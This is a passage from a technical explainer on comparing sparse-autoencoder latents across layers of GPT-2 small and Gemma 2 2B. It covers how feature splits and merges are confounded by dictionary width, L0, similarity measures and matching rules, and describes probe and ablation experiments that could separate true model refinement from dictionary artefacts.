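- **Before only.** The latent helps to reconstruct the state before the MLP but not the MLP's output. Its feature may well survive the layer, because the residual stream carries it past the MLP.
- **Shared.** The latent contributes to both.
- **Newly computed.** The latent contributes only to the MLP's output.

The mask also makes it possible to work out what a new latent responds to. If latent $i$ has activation $f_i(x)$ and decoder vector $d_i$ in the state before the MLP, and new latent $j$ has encoder vector $e_j$, then $i$ contributes

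$$f_i(x)\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$$

to the input of $j$. One can calculate this for a single text or average it over many. For example, if $d_i$ is (1, 0, 0), $e_j$ is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and latent $i$ is active at 4, the contribution is 2.

Lindsey and colleagues often found that a new latent represented a more abstract concept and that its strongest inputs represented specific instances of that concept. One new latent fires on words that indicate uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Each of its inputs fires on just one of these words, in certain contexts.

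This is better evidence of merging than a correlation between two separately trained SAEs, because the links come from the weights of a dictionary trained to predict the MLP's output. But Lindsey and colleagues call the finding anecdotal and don't report how many new latents are more abstract than their inputs. The links also run through the crosscoder's encoder, not the MLP's neurons. If the MLP wrote three similar but distinct vectors for "special", "particular" and "exceptional", a crosscoder with a limited number of latents might still use one for all three. The three vectors must then have something in common, but the MLP may not write a single direction for uniqueness that later layers use.

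The shared latents had substantial decoder vectors both before and after the MLP, but the directions of the two vectors were only weakly related on average. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs pass on many features unchanged but along a different direction. A new direction after an MLP is therefore not enough to show that the MLP has computed a new feature.

### AND-like and OR-like pairs in GPT-2 small

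When comparing neighbouring layers, Balcells and colleagues also searched for later latents with exactly two close counterparts in the layer before, where both counterparts had a necessity or a sufficiency of at least 0.999. Their examples include the following, with GPT-3.5's descriptions shortened.

| Pattern | Layers | Earlier latents | Later latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 to 2 | Baltic places; place names, especially in Estonia, and people in legal matters | Estonia |
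| AND | 1 to 2 | animals, specifically sheep; the word "Lamb" | lamb |
| OR | 0 to 1 | organisations with "Life" in their name; MetLife Stadium and Half-Life | "Life" |
| OR | 1 to 2 | current status or ongoing actions; current states or occurrences | "currently" |

If two earlier latents each have a necessity of 0.99, both were active on at least 98% of the tokens where the later one fired, as an AND requires. If both have a sufficiency near 1, the later latent nearly always fires when either one is active, as an OR requires.

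Each measure covers only half of the definition. They don't check that an AND fires whenever both inputs do, or that an OR doesn't fire when neither input does. These omissions matter most if the two earlier latents are near-duplicates. In the table below, A and B are the earlier latents and C is the later one.

| Case | A fires on | B fires on | Both fire on | C fires on | Necessity of A, B | Sufficiency of A, B |
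|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real AND | 300 tokens | 200 | 50 | those 50 | 1, 1 | 0.17, 0.25 |
| Real OR | 100 | 50 | 0 | all 150 | 0.67, 0.33 | 1, 1 |
| Duplicates, narrower C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 of them | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Duplicates, broader C | 100 | 100 | 100 | those and 100 others | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

In the third case, C is just the child of a feature that appears twice in the earlier SAE, but it passes the test for an AND. In the fourth, C is a broader latent that passes the test for an OR. If all three latents fired on the same 100 tokens, they would pass both tests.

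Tokens on which only one of A and B fires are more informative, because C should be silent on them if it computes an AND and active if it computes an OR. If A and B are near-duplicates, there are few such tokens and so little evidence for either operation. Balcells and colleagues do not report this check. The two latents behind "currently" have almost the same description, so they are likely candidates for duplicates.

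In the "Life" example, the later latent probably simply joins two tokens for the same word. GPT-2's tokeniser uses one token for "Life" after a space and another for "Life" inside a longer string, as in "MetLife". The earlier latents describe the state entering layer 0, which contains only the token's embedding and position, so they can't respond to the rest of a name like "MetLife Stadium". The first layer may have written a direction common to both tokens, or their embeddings may already have been so similar that the next SAE needed only one latent.

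Removing the earlier latents one at a time does not settle such cases. As Balcells and colleagues note, if two siblings each suffice to activate the later latent, removing only one has no effect, so both look irrelevant. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a general version of this for circuits. Disrupting one input in a normal run can find all the inputs of an AND but not all those of an OR, while the reverse is true of restoring one input in a disrupted run. The difficulty disappears if only one input can be active at a time, as with two spellings.

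### When only the dictionary merges

A general latent can also replace several specific ones because the later SAE is narrower or has a poorly chosen L0. In both columns below, the earlier SAE has three latents, one for each punctuation mark. In the left column, the MLP writes a common direction, as before. In the right column, the marks already share a component of 2, the layer adds nothing, and the later SAE has room for only one punctuation latent.

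| On a comma | The model merges | Only the dictionary merges |
|---|---|---|
| State before the layer | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (2, 3, 0, 0) |
| What the layer adds | (4, 0, 0, 0) | nothing |
| State after the layer | (4, 3, 0, 0) | (2, 3, 0, 0) |
| Direction of the later latent | (0.92, 0.23, 0.23, 0.23) | (0.76, 0.38, 0.38, 0.38) |
| Squared error of the later SAE | 6 | 6 |
| Part of the later direction that the earlier three can express | 16% of its squared length | all of it |

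A later latent that fires on all three marks would get the same label whether the layer or the dictionary merged the earlier features. If only the dictionary merged them, the latent's direction is an average of the earlier latents' directions, so it lies in their span. A direction outside that span suggests that the layer merged the features, but an MLP could also produce one by passing a feature on along a different direction without merging anything.

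Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed how a narrow dictionary mixes features. They gave an SAE with a single latent two artificial features in perpendicular directions. When the features occurred independently, the latent matched the first one. When the second occurred only alongside the first, on a fifth of the inputs containing the first, the latent also acquired a component of the second, about a quarter as large as its component of the first. A stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent this, because including the second feature never makes the latent fire more often. The latent mixes the features because this lowers the reconstruction error, an effect the paper calls hedging.

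To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, they added 64 latents to SAEs already trained on layer 12 and continued training the SAEs, leaving the model unchanged. If an old latent had partly represented a feature that had no latent of its own, its direction should lose some of that feature once a new latent represents it. This happened at every width they tried, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much more strongly at 4,096 or fewer. In one case, a single new latent came to fire on style sheets in HTML code. The old latent that changed most in response fires on the attribute "rel", which web pages use to link to style sheets and other files.

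Hedging also limits the use of Matryoshka SAEs for comparing layers. Their smallest nested dictionaries behave like very narrow SAEs, so Matryoshka SAEs hedge more than ordinary SAEs, although they reduce absorption. They could therefore introduce a false merge while removing a false split.

Too few active latents can have the same effect as too few latents overall. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, used 50 artificial features, 11 of which were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered them exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the squared error was 2.73. A dictionary with the correct directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0, so training favours the mixed latents. An L0 of 18 also produced some mixed latents, though many others remained correct. *Sparse but Wrong* concludes that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.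 The right L0 can also differ between layers, so SAEs with the same L0 may mix features to different degrees. In one public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, L0 falls from 71 at layer 9 to 54 at layer 10, and some latents could merge there for that reason alone.

Mixing features doesn't always produce a single general latent. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 SAEs trained on 256 artificial features. None had a latent that met the study's criterion for merging two features, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. These SAEs recovered very few individual features, so the result may not carry over to better-trained ones. Still, it suggests that a dictionary short of capacity may blur features together without forming a recognisable merge.

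### Generalising and specialising in the same layer

If layers can merge features, features do not necessarily become more specific with depth. Three of the four pairs from GPT-2 small are between layers 1 and 2. In these pairs, the same layer appears to narrow two features to "Estonia" and "lamb" and broaden another to "currently".

A more reliable example comes from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code with nearly all the weights set to zero, which makes individual connections easier to follow. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The first MLP writes to two channels, which are single numbers in the residual stream. One channel carries the general feature and is positive on both kinds of mark, while the other carries the specific feature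 and is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first channel to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that one neuron in the same circuit fires on double quotes and another on single quotes. The two accounts are consistent if the first channel adds the neurons' outputs and the second subtracts them.

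| Token | Double-quote neuron | Single-quote neuron | Sum: any quote | Difference: type of quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double quote | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Single quote | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An SAE trained on these two channels would probably not capture the merge. It would learn one latent for each kind of quote and none for quotes in general, even though the attention head uses the general channel to find its target. The states (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so the two specific latents describe both states exactly, and sparsity discourages a third.

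Features can also become general and then specific again. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active in each. These led to a shared concept of largeness, which the model then translated into the language of the question. Comparing only the late layers would show a general concept splitting by language but miss the earlier step that joined the languages.

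The search method also affects whether researchers find splits or merges. Searching for high necessity favours splits, because specific latents that merge have high sufficiency for the general one instead. Balcells and colleagues found specialising latents, such as those for "evidence" and "special", by grouping latents by necessity, so these examples don't show that splitting is more common than merging in GPT-2 small.

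## Why similarity measures cannot tell the two kinds of splitting apart

Similarity measures compare latents only by their activations or directions. As the toy model of punctuation illustrated, these can be identical whether the model has refined a feature or the later SAE merely has finer latents. The number of splits a study finds also depends on how it pairs latents and how finely each layer's SAE divides the model's state.

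### A parent and two children in numbers

In a sample of 10 million tokens, a latent for the word "charge" fires on 1,000, always at strength 1. The SAE at the next layer has two latents instead. One fires on the 300 legal uses and the other on the 700 electrical ones, also at strength 1. The four measures that Balcells and colleagues used in GPT-2 small give these values:

| Measure | Parent and legal child | Parent and electrical child |
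|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficiency | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Sufficiency and Jaccard similarity agree because neither child ever fires without the parent. If the parent fires on a share $p$ of all tokens and a child on a share $q$, the correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}}$$

which is close to $\sqrt{q/p}$ when both latents are rare. For a parent that fired on half of all tokens and split in the same proportions, the correlations would be only 0.42 and 0.73.

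At the 0.95 correlation threshold that Balcells and colleagues chose, one latent counts as disappearing and two count as new. Nothing links the three, so the split is not recorded. If the split were more lopsided, with the children taking 50 and 950 tokens, their correlations with the parent would be 0.22 and 0.97. The parent would then count as passed through to the next layer, and only the smaller child would count as new.

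A threshold of 0.5 would link the parent to both children, but it would also link latents that are much less closely related. In GPT-2 small, a latent described as "sensitive issues or controversy" has a correlation of 0.60 with one described as "MDA and ADA-related entities". GPT-3.5's descriptions are unreliable, so the two latents may have more in common than their descriptions suggest. Still, a correlation of 0.55 isn't enough on its own to identify a child.

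The measures also depend on how strongly the parent fires. If it fires at 10 on legal uses and at 1 on electrical ones, its correlations with the legal and electrical children become 0.99 and 0.15. Under the 20% cut-off for the other three measures, the parent no longer counts as firing on electrical uses, so its necessity for the electrical child drops from 1 to 0. By every measure, the legal child now looks like the parent carried over, and the electrical child looks unrelated to the parent.

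The table would be identical if the same two latents came from a wider SAE at the parent's layer. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines width-wise splitting by exactly this firing pattern, and the "charge" example meets the same definition between layers.

### What a transport plan records

Suvorikova and colleagues developed a comparison that can at least represent a split. They give each latent an energy, which is its average squared activation, and scale the energies so that each dictionary's total is 1. A transport plan then distributes the energy of every latent in one dictionary among the latents of the other, so that each latent on the receiving side gets exactly its own share. Moving energy between two latents costs

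$$c = 2(1 - s)$$

per unit, where $s$ is the similarity of their activation patterns. The method looks for a plan with a low total cost, plus a small term that favours spreading the energy out.

In the idealised split, $s$ is the square root of the child's share of the parent's energy. If the parent fires equally strongly on all uses, the legal child has a similarity of $\sqrt{0.3}$, or 0.55, which matches the correlation above. If the parent fires ten times as strongly on legal uses, the legal child's share of the energy rises to 98%, although it still covers only 30% of the tokens.

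For the original 300 and 700 tokens, the plan sends 30% of the parent's energy to one child and 70% to the other. The distance between the two dictionaries is therefore 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.33 = 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is substantial even though in this model the children together reconstruct exactly what the parent did. The plan shows that the parent split and in what proportions, but it would be the same if the second dictionary were just a wider one.

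It can also be hard to tell a split from absorption. Suppose the first SAE has a "charge" latent that fires on all 1,000 tokens and a "legal charge" latent that fires on 300 of them. In the second SAE, the general latent fires only on the other 700, and the legal latent has absorbed its role on the 300. If all activations in the first SAE have equal strength, the similarities are:

| First SAE | General latent in second SAE | Legal latent in second SAE |
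|---|---|---|
| "Charge" (1,000 tokens) | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| "Legal charge" (300 tokens) | 0 | 1 |

The first row has the same values as the split. Only the second row shows that the legal latent already existed, so anyone who traces the general latent alone would report that it had split in two.

These results treat a small family of latents in isolation. In a whole dictionary, all the latents share the same energy, and even two SAEs at one layer can produce something like a partial split. Suvorikova and colleagues trained several 64-latent SAEs on the same layer and data of a tiny story-writing model. The SAEs differed only in their starting weights. Two of them each had a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan sent 99% of one latent's energy to the other, but this was only 55% of the receiving latent's energy. Had the SAEs come from neighbouring layers, the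 pair could have been mistaken for a broad latent and one of its children.

The paper compares only SAEs trained at the same place in a model. Its result about splits also applies to neighbouring layers, because activation similarity requires only two sets of activations on the same tokens. Its comparisons of directions are harder to apply across layers, since a feature's direction can change from one layer to the next.

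### When directions and activations disagree

Some studies compare decoder directions instead of activations. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that these two similarity measures can disagree completely, even when the latents reconstruct the state perfectly.

In their first example, the state always lies along one direction but varies in length. One latent fires when the length is 2 or less, and another fires when it is greater. They have the same direction, so their direction similarity is 1, but they never fire together, so their activation similarity is 0. In the second example, the state always lies along (1, 1), and one latent points along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1). They always fire together at equal strength, so their activation similarity is 1, but their directions are perpendicular, so their direction similarity is 0.

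Splits tend to resemble the first example. In the idealised split, both children keep the parent's direction, so each has a direction similarity of 1 with the parent, but their activation similarities are only 0.55 and 0.84. In the toy model of punctuation, the comma latent has a direction similarity of 0.87 with the general latent and an activation similarity of 0.58. A researcher who matches latents by direction may therefore conclude that the parent has survived, while one who matches them by correlation concludes that it has vanished.

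The main studies use different similarity measures, so they would describe the same split differently, although neither choice is wrong. Balcells and colleagues tried direction similarity in GPT-2 small, found the early results unpromising and relied on activations instead. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* relies on direction similarity in Gemma 2 2B and reports that it predicts fairly well which latents will be active together.

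One might hope that the latents' effects on the model's output would settle the matter. For two SAEs at one layer, Suvorikova and colleagues show that if the rest of the model were linear, the similarity of two latents' effects would be

$$s_{\text{effect}} = s_{\text{activation}} \times \cos(\text{effect of } d_j,\ \text{effect of } d_k)$$

where $d_j$ and $d_k$ are the latents' directions. Children that share the parent's direction have a cosine of 1, so their scores are again 0.55 and 0.84. When the directions differ slightly, the result can be surprising. If later layers ignore the component that two nearly parallel latents share, the latents can have opposite effects on the output.

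### How the matching rule shapes the answer

After computing a similarity score for every pair of latents, researchers need a rule for deciding which ones correspond. This rule can hide a real split or create a false one.

SAE Match, the one-to-one method in *Mechanistic Permutability*, compares the latents' weights after rescaling them, because the model's state grows with depth. It can pair "charge" with only one of its two children. It has to match the other child to a leftover latent, however little the two have in common. The paper acknowledges that some features do not fit one-to-one matching.

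By contrast, the nearest-predecessor rule in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* can match several later latents to the same earlier one, so it can represent a split. But it also produces a split whenever two latents share a nearest neighbour. For example, a "wolf" latent at layer 5 may have no real counterpart at layer 4. If its nearest neighbour there is a "sheep" latent, and the layer-5 "lamb" latent has the same nearest neighbour, the sheep latent appears to split into lambs and wolves. Requiring a minimum similarity would remove the weakest of these links, but not those between related concepts.

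When both SAEs have the same width, the rule cannot classify latents as new without also classifying some as split. Each later latent is linked to exactly one earlier latent, so if one earlier latent has no successor, another must have at least two. Even if each later latent were linked to a random earlier one, about 26% of the earlier latents would have two or more successors and 37% would have none.

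The table shows how different rules treat the "charge" example when they use activation similarity and no other latent is a closer match.

| Rule | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Correlation of at least 0.95 | one latent disappears and two appear |
| One-to-one assignment | the parent continues as one child, and the other child gets an unrelated partner |
| Nearest predecessor for each later latent | the parent splits in two |
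| Nearest successor for each earlier latent | the parent continues as the electrical child |
| Transport plan | 30% of the parent goes to one child and 70% to the other |

The choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching matters less for latents that have a near-copy in the other dictionary. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with different starting weights on layer 7 of GPT-2. They used both methods to find latents that had a match with a direction similarity of at least 0.7, and the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%. But this comparison only tests whether a latent has a close match, not what happens when two latents have the same closest match, as the children in a split do.

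Suvorikova and colleagues found a case where the choice of matching rule mattered more. They tested whether five small SAEs disagreed more with one another on stories about families than on stories about animals. Using the same activation similarities, the difference was 1.1 times its standard error with one-to-one matching, 6.9 times with nearest-neighbour matching, and 15.0 times with energy-weighted transport. A conclusion about two dictionaries can therefore depend on the rule as well as on the dictionaries. The largest number doesn't identify the best method, because the methods measure somewhat different things.

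A better measure of distance doesn't remove the problem. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, represent a latent by the model's states at the tokens where it fires most strongly, weighted by its activations. To compare latents from two layers, they look up both sets of tokens in the same layer's states and calculate how far one set would have to move to become the other. A language model then compared descriptions of 100 matched pairs and judged this many of them similar:

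| Layers | Distance between sets of states | Direction similarity | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream, 5 and 6 | 68% | 66% | 56% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output, 12 and 13 | 59% | 20% | 17% |

The improvement on Gemma 2 is large. However, Cao, Do and Thai still match each latent to its nearest counterpart in the other layer, so unrelated latents can be matched to the same one. The rule also links the roughly four in ten Gemma pairs that did not count as similar. Using only the strongest tokens could also hide a real split. If the "charge" latent fires most strongly on legal uses, its representation may contain no electrical uses.

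### Equal width does not mean equal fineness

Comparing two SAEs of the same width does not rule out width-wise splitting. How finely an SAE divides a particular feature depends not only on its number of latents but also on how many can be active at once, on chance during training, and on what else the SAE has to represent.

A small error in an SAE's L0 can have a large effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with different L0s on a toy model in which an average of 2.0 features were active. As the SAE's L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7, the latents increasingly mixed correlated features. Below 1.7, which is 15% less than the true value, the latents bore almost no resemblance to the true features. Real models may be less sensitive to this error, but an L0 that suits one layer can still be wrong for another. If 60 features are typically active at layer 4 and 80 at layer 5, an L0 of 70 is too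 high for layer 4 and too low for layer 5.

Training adds differences of its own. In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues used SAEs with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other training runs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%. These figures depend on the sparsity of the SAE as well as its type:

| SAE at layer 7 of GPT-2 | L0 | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
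|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 80 | 50% | 12% |
| L1 penalty | 62 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 62% | 3% |

The L1 SAE was the most reproducible but reconstructed the state less well than the TopK SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* also reports that L1 SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

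Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that fail to reappear occupy a more limited part of the state space than stable latents do, and that this part is much the same in every run, so these latents are not just noise. Different runs seem to divide the same region differently. The researchers reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which shared a single plane. The SAEs consistently recovered the other 80, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. If two layers both contain such a region, their SAEs may divide it differently even though the region hasn't changed. Some latents in one dictionary will then overlap with several in the other and look like their parents.

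In GPT-2, most latents that had a match in the next layer also reappeared across training runs. So when a latent has no match at the next layer, the first question is whether a second SAE at its own layer would have found it. But chance in training doesn't explain every trend. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents generally become more reproducible with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Yet Balcells and colleagues found that turnover in GPT-2 small rises late in the model, where it should fall if starting weights were the main cause. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different SAEs and thresholds.

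The number of features may also change between layers, which can split a latent even if its own feature stays the same. At the first layer, an SAE may need many of its latents for individual tokens. If the model no longer keeps 1,000 of those token features at a later layer, the SAE there can use 1,000 latents for other features, including two for the legal and electrical senses of "charge". The model could have represented both senses equally well at the earlier layer, where the SAE had too few latents to give each sense its own.

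### SAE Match in the early layers of Gemma 2

The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B are a real example of equal width with unequal sparsity. *Mechanistic Permutability* applied SAE Match to SAEs with about 16,000 latents at every layer. GPT-4o mini then rated the descriptions of matched latents as the same, possibly the same or different. In the early layers, almost no pairs were rated the same, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. The rate at which matched latents fired together followed a similar pattern but never fell to zero.

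The researchers mainly blame differences in L0, which varies a great deal in the early layers:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6–10 | 11–24 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 102 | 108 | 141 | 59 | 125 | 68 | 69–77 | 70–83 | 116 |

To test this explanation, the researchers chose a different set of SAEs whose L0 varied as little as possible from layer to layer. They then used the matched latents to predict each layer's state from the previous layer's, and the predictions improved significantly. The level of L0 may matter as well as its jumps between layers. In a separate test on layers 20 and 21, the predictions explained the most variance at an L0 of about 70. The researchers suggest that matching all the latents correctly becomes harder when more than 100 are active.

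But L0 can't fully explain this, because it is nearly constant from layer 5 to layer 10, where matched latents still rarely had the same description. The paper also suggests that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions hard to compare. Alternatively, the model may change its representations more in these layers, in which case one-to-one matching should fail even with the best choice of SAEs.

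The jumps in L0 could by themselves produce apparent splits and merges. From layer 4 to layer 5, L0 falls from 125 to 68 while the width stays the same. A parent at layer 4 may be missing at layer 5 just because of this drop, like the latent for "a" words that Peng and colleagues lost under a tight limit on active latents. From layer 3 to layer 4, L0 rises from 59 to 125, and a general latent could appear where there had been only specific ones. SAE Match would hide both changes because it gives each latent a single partner. Nearest-predecessor matching could report the missing parent as a split, and its output would not show that the change in L0 was responsible.

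## Experiments that can separate model refinement from a finer dictionary

Model refinement and a finer dictionary lead to different predictions about wider dictionaries at the earlier layer, the information in the earlier state, and the effect of removing the contributions of the blocks between the two states. Experiments can separate the two explanations by testing these predictions. In the examples below, the parent belongs to the SAE for the state entering layer 4, and the children belong to the SAE for the state entering layer 5.

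### Crossing layers with dictionary widths

The simplest check uses four SAEs, a narrow and a wide one at each of the two layers. A researcher takes the tokens on which the parent fires, sorts them by which child fires at layer 5, and looks in all four SAEs for latents that match these groups of tokens. The researcher does not use the latents' descriptions to find matches.

| Layer 4, narrow | Layer 4, wide | Layer 5, narrow | Layer 5, wide | Interpretation |
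|---|---|---|---|---|
| parent | children | children | children | the distinction was already available at layer 4 |
| parent | parent | children | children | fits refinement, unless the wide SAE at layer 4 was still too narrow |
| parent | children | parent | children | splitting by width at both layers, with no split between them |
| parent | parent | parent | children | undecided, since a new but faint distinction and chance in training both fit |

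In the first row, the appearance of the child features at layer 5 does not prove that the model computed a new distinction, because a larger dictionary found them without using the output of layer 4's attention block or MLP.

The grid can mislead in both directions when a layer strengthens a distinction that was already there. In the earlier example of gradual refinement, the two meanings of "charge" had the states (1, $c$, 0) and (1, 0, $c$), and a second latent reduced the squared error by $c^2/2$. Say that the narrow SAE could save 0.30 by using that latent elsewhere, and the wide SAE only 0.10, because it already covers the more valuable features. If $c$ reaches 1 at layer 5, the second latent saves 0.50 there and both SAEs have the children. The result at layer 4 depends on how strong the distinction was:

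| $c$ at layer 4 | Error saved at layer 4 | Layer 4, narrow | Layer 4, wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03 | parent | parent |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | parent | children |

With $c$ at 0.25, the distinction looks new in the grid, although a quarter of it was already present. The layer appears to have done nothing when $c$ is 0.50, even though it doubled the difference. A wide SAE can also have a latent for "legal charge" before the model has combined "charge" with its context, because the SAE's encoder can compute the conjunction itself.

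Two controls would make the grid more reliable. One is to train a second SAE with different starting weights in each cell, to see how often a child is missing by chance. The other is to vary L0 as well as width, because Peng and colleagues found that a parent can disappear and reappear depending on how many latents may be active.

Neither Balcells and colleagues nor the study of feature flow in Gemma 2 2B built such a grid, because each used a single width. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of two widths at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, so a grid for that model would need new training only for the controls.

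### Probing the earlier state for the children

A linear probe, which is a weighted sum with a cut-off, can test the layer 4 state without relying on any SAE at that layer. The researcher collects the tokens on which the parent fires, labels each with the child that fires at layer 5, and trains the probe to predict the label from the layer 4 state. If the later dictionary is only finer, the probe should do well. If attention has not yet brought in the context that separates the children, the probe should do no better than always guessing the more common child.

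Success shows only that the information is available. The probe has labels to learn from, which neither the SAE nor the model has, and it can pick up differences too small to matter to either. In the "charge" example, add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number in the state. For two equally common meanings, the best linear probe then has these accuracies:

| $c$ | Error saved by a second latent | Probe accuracy |
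|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 96% |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | over 99.9% |

At $c$ = 0.25, the probe has 96% accuracy on a distinction that neither of the SAEs above would represent. This accuracy does not show whether layer 4 or any later layer uses the distinction.

A probe can also succeed before an MLP has computed anything. The "charge" latent fires only on that word, so when it fires, the context alone determines which child is right. A probe that uses only the context would score perfectly even if the model had not yet formed "legal charge" as a unit. Adding other words from legal texts to the training set makes the task harder, but a weighted sum with a cut-off can still separate "charge" in a legal context from everything else.

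Probing is unreliable for latents that rarely fire. The state in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so if the parent fires on 1,000 tokens, a linear probe can almost always fit any set of labels on them perfectly, even random ones. Probes should therefore be judged only by their accuracy on new texts that do not repeat the same phrases. Otherwise, a probe that has learned "murder charge" and "electric charge" as fixed phrases would appear to have found the two meanings.

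A probe's failure is stronger evidence than its success, but it isn't conclusive. There may be too few examples, or the distinction may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Repeating the probe at every layer helps with both problems. A jump from chance to high accuracy across one layer is consistent with refinement there, whereas high accuracy from the embedding onwards rules it out.

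### Removing the parent

Interventions change the model's state and measure what happens to the children. The usual one is to ablate the parent, which means removing its contribution at layer 4 and running the model on to layer 5. Balcells and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small. They encoded the state with the SAE, set one latent to zero, decoded the result, and added back the original reconstruction error. With $x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$, the new state is

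$$x' = (\hat{x} - f_i(x)\,d_i) + \varepsilon = x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

If the error $\varepsilon$ were not added back, everything the SAE failed to reconstruct would disappear along with the latent. The later latents would then respond to the SAE's reconstruction error as well as to the removal.

For each of their four similarity measures, they divided the scores into ten ranges and drew ten pairs of latents per range from each of the 11 pairs of neighbouring layers, or 1,100 pairs per measure. They recorded the average change in the later latent. The effect grew with similarity on all four measures, least clearly for Jaccard similarity, but they describe the link between correlation and causal effect as weak. Some of that weakness may arise because they measured changes in raw activation. Maximum activation varies widely between latents, so a small relative change in one latent can count for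 more than the complete loss of another.

Redundant latents also hide effects, since removing one of two near-duplicates changes little if the other is enough to activate the child. Removing both would reveal the effect, but requires knowing in advance which latents to group.

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* contains a larger deactivation experiment on Gemma 2 2B. The researchers took 35 web texts, chose five tokens from each, and sampled up to 25 active latents per token at layers 6, 12 and 18, for a total of 13,106. They subtracted each target's matched predecessors from the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, separately and together, and measured

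$$1 - \frac{\text{new activation of the target}}{\text{old activation of the target}}$$

which is 1 if the target switches off completely. Because this is a ratio, differences in scale between latents matter less.

Removing the most similar predecessor worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five most similar, so direction similarity carries causal information. Removing a target's only active predecessor had a larger effect than removing one of several. In most cases with several predecessors, switching the target off required removing all of them. The target often remained active even when none of its matched predecessors were active, so the researchers conclude that their method misses some of the causes.

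The results show that later latents depend on earlier ones, often on several at once, but not what a layer contributed to a split, because both explanations predict that removing the parent will stop the child latents from firing. In the toy model of punctuation, the parent contributes (4, 1, 1, 1) on every mark. If a comma's state is already (4, 3, 0, 0) at layer 4, removing the parent leaves (0, 2, −1, −1). The comma latent at layer 5 has the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), so it scores 1.2, well below its threshold of 4. If the state is instead (4, 1, 1, 1) and the layer adds the distinction, removing the parent leaves (0, 0, 0, 0). Even if the layer still adds (0, 2, −1, −1), the comma latent again scores only 1.2.

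The comma latent stops activating in both cases because it depends on the general punctuation component, which the ablation removes whether or not the layer computed anything.

### Blocking what the layer adds

A more direct test leaves the parent in place and removes what the attention block and MLP in layer 4 contribute. Setting their outputs to zero would also remove changes that have nothing to do with the split. It is better to replace each output with its average over the tokens on which the parent fires. This keeps any change that all those tokens share and removes whatever separates the children. In the toy model, the additions for the three marks average to zero, so the results on a comma are:

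| Intervention | Distinction already present at layer 4 | Distinction computed by the layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | comma latent fires at 5 | comma latent fires at 5 |
| Remove the parent | silent | silent |
| Replace the layer's output with its average | fires at 5 | silent |

The two explanations differ only in the last row. When the layer's output is replaced, the state in the right-hand column stays at (4, 1, 1, 1), and the comma latent scores 3.8 on that state.

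Researchers can estimate the same thing without changing the model, because the state is a sum. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the encoder vectors of two children, the difference between their scores at layer 5, apart from a constant, is

$$(e_1 - e_2)\cdot x_5 = (e_1 - e_2)\cdot x_4 + (e_1 - e_2)\cdot \text{attn}_4 + (e_1 - e_2)\cdot \text{mlp}_4$$

On a comma, the comma latent outscores the full-stop latent by 1.8. All of that difference comes from $x_4$ if the distinction was already present, or from the two blocks if the layer computed it. The equation also gives each block's contribution.

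Blocking attention can also change the MLP's output, because the MLP takes attention's output as part of its input. Replacing the attention output and recomputing the MLP's output measures attention's total effect, while keeping the MLP's original output measures only the direct effect. If attention brings in the context for "charge", the child features should lose their separation when attention is blocked and the MLP's output is recomputed.

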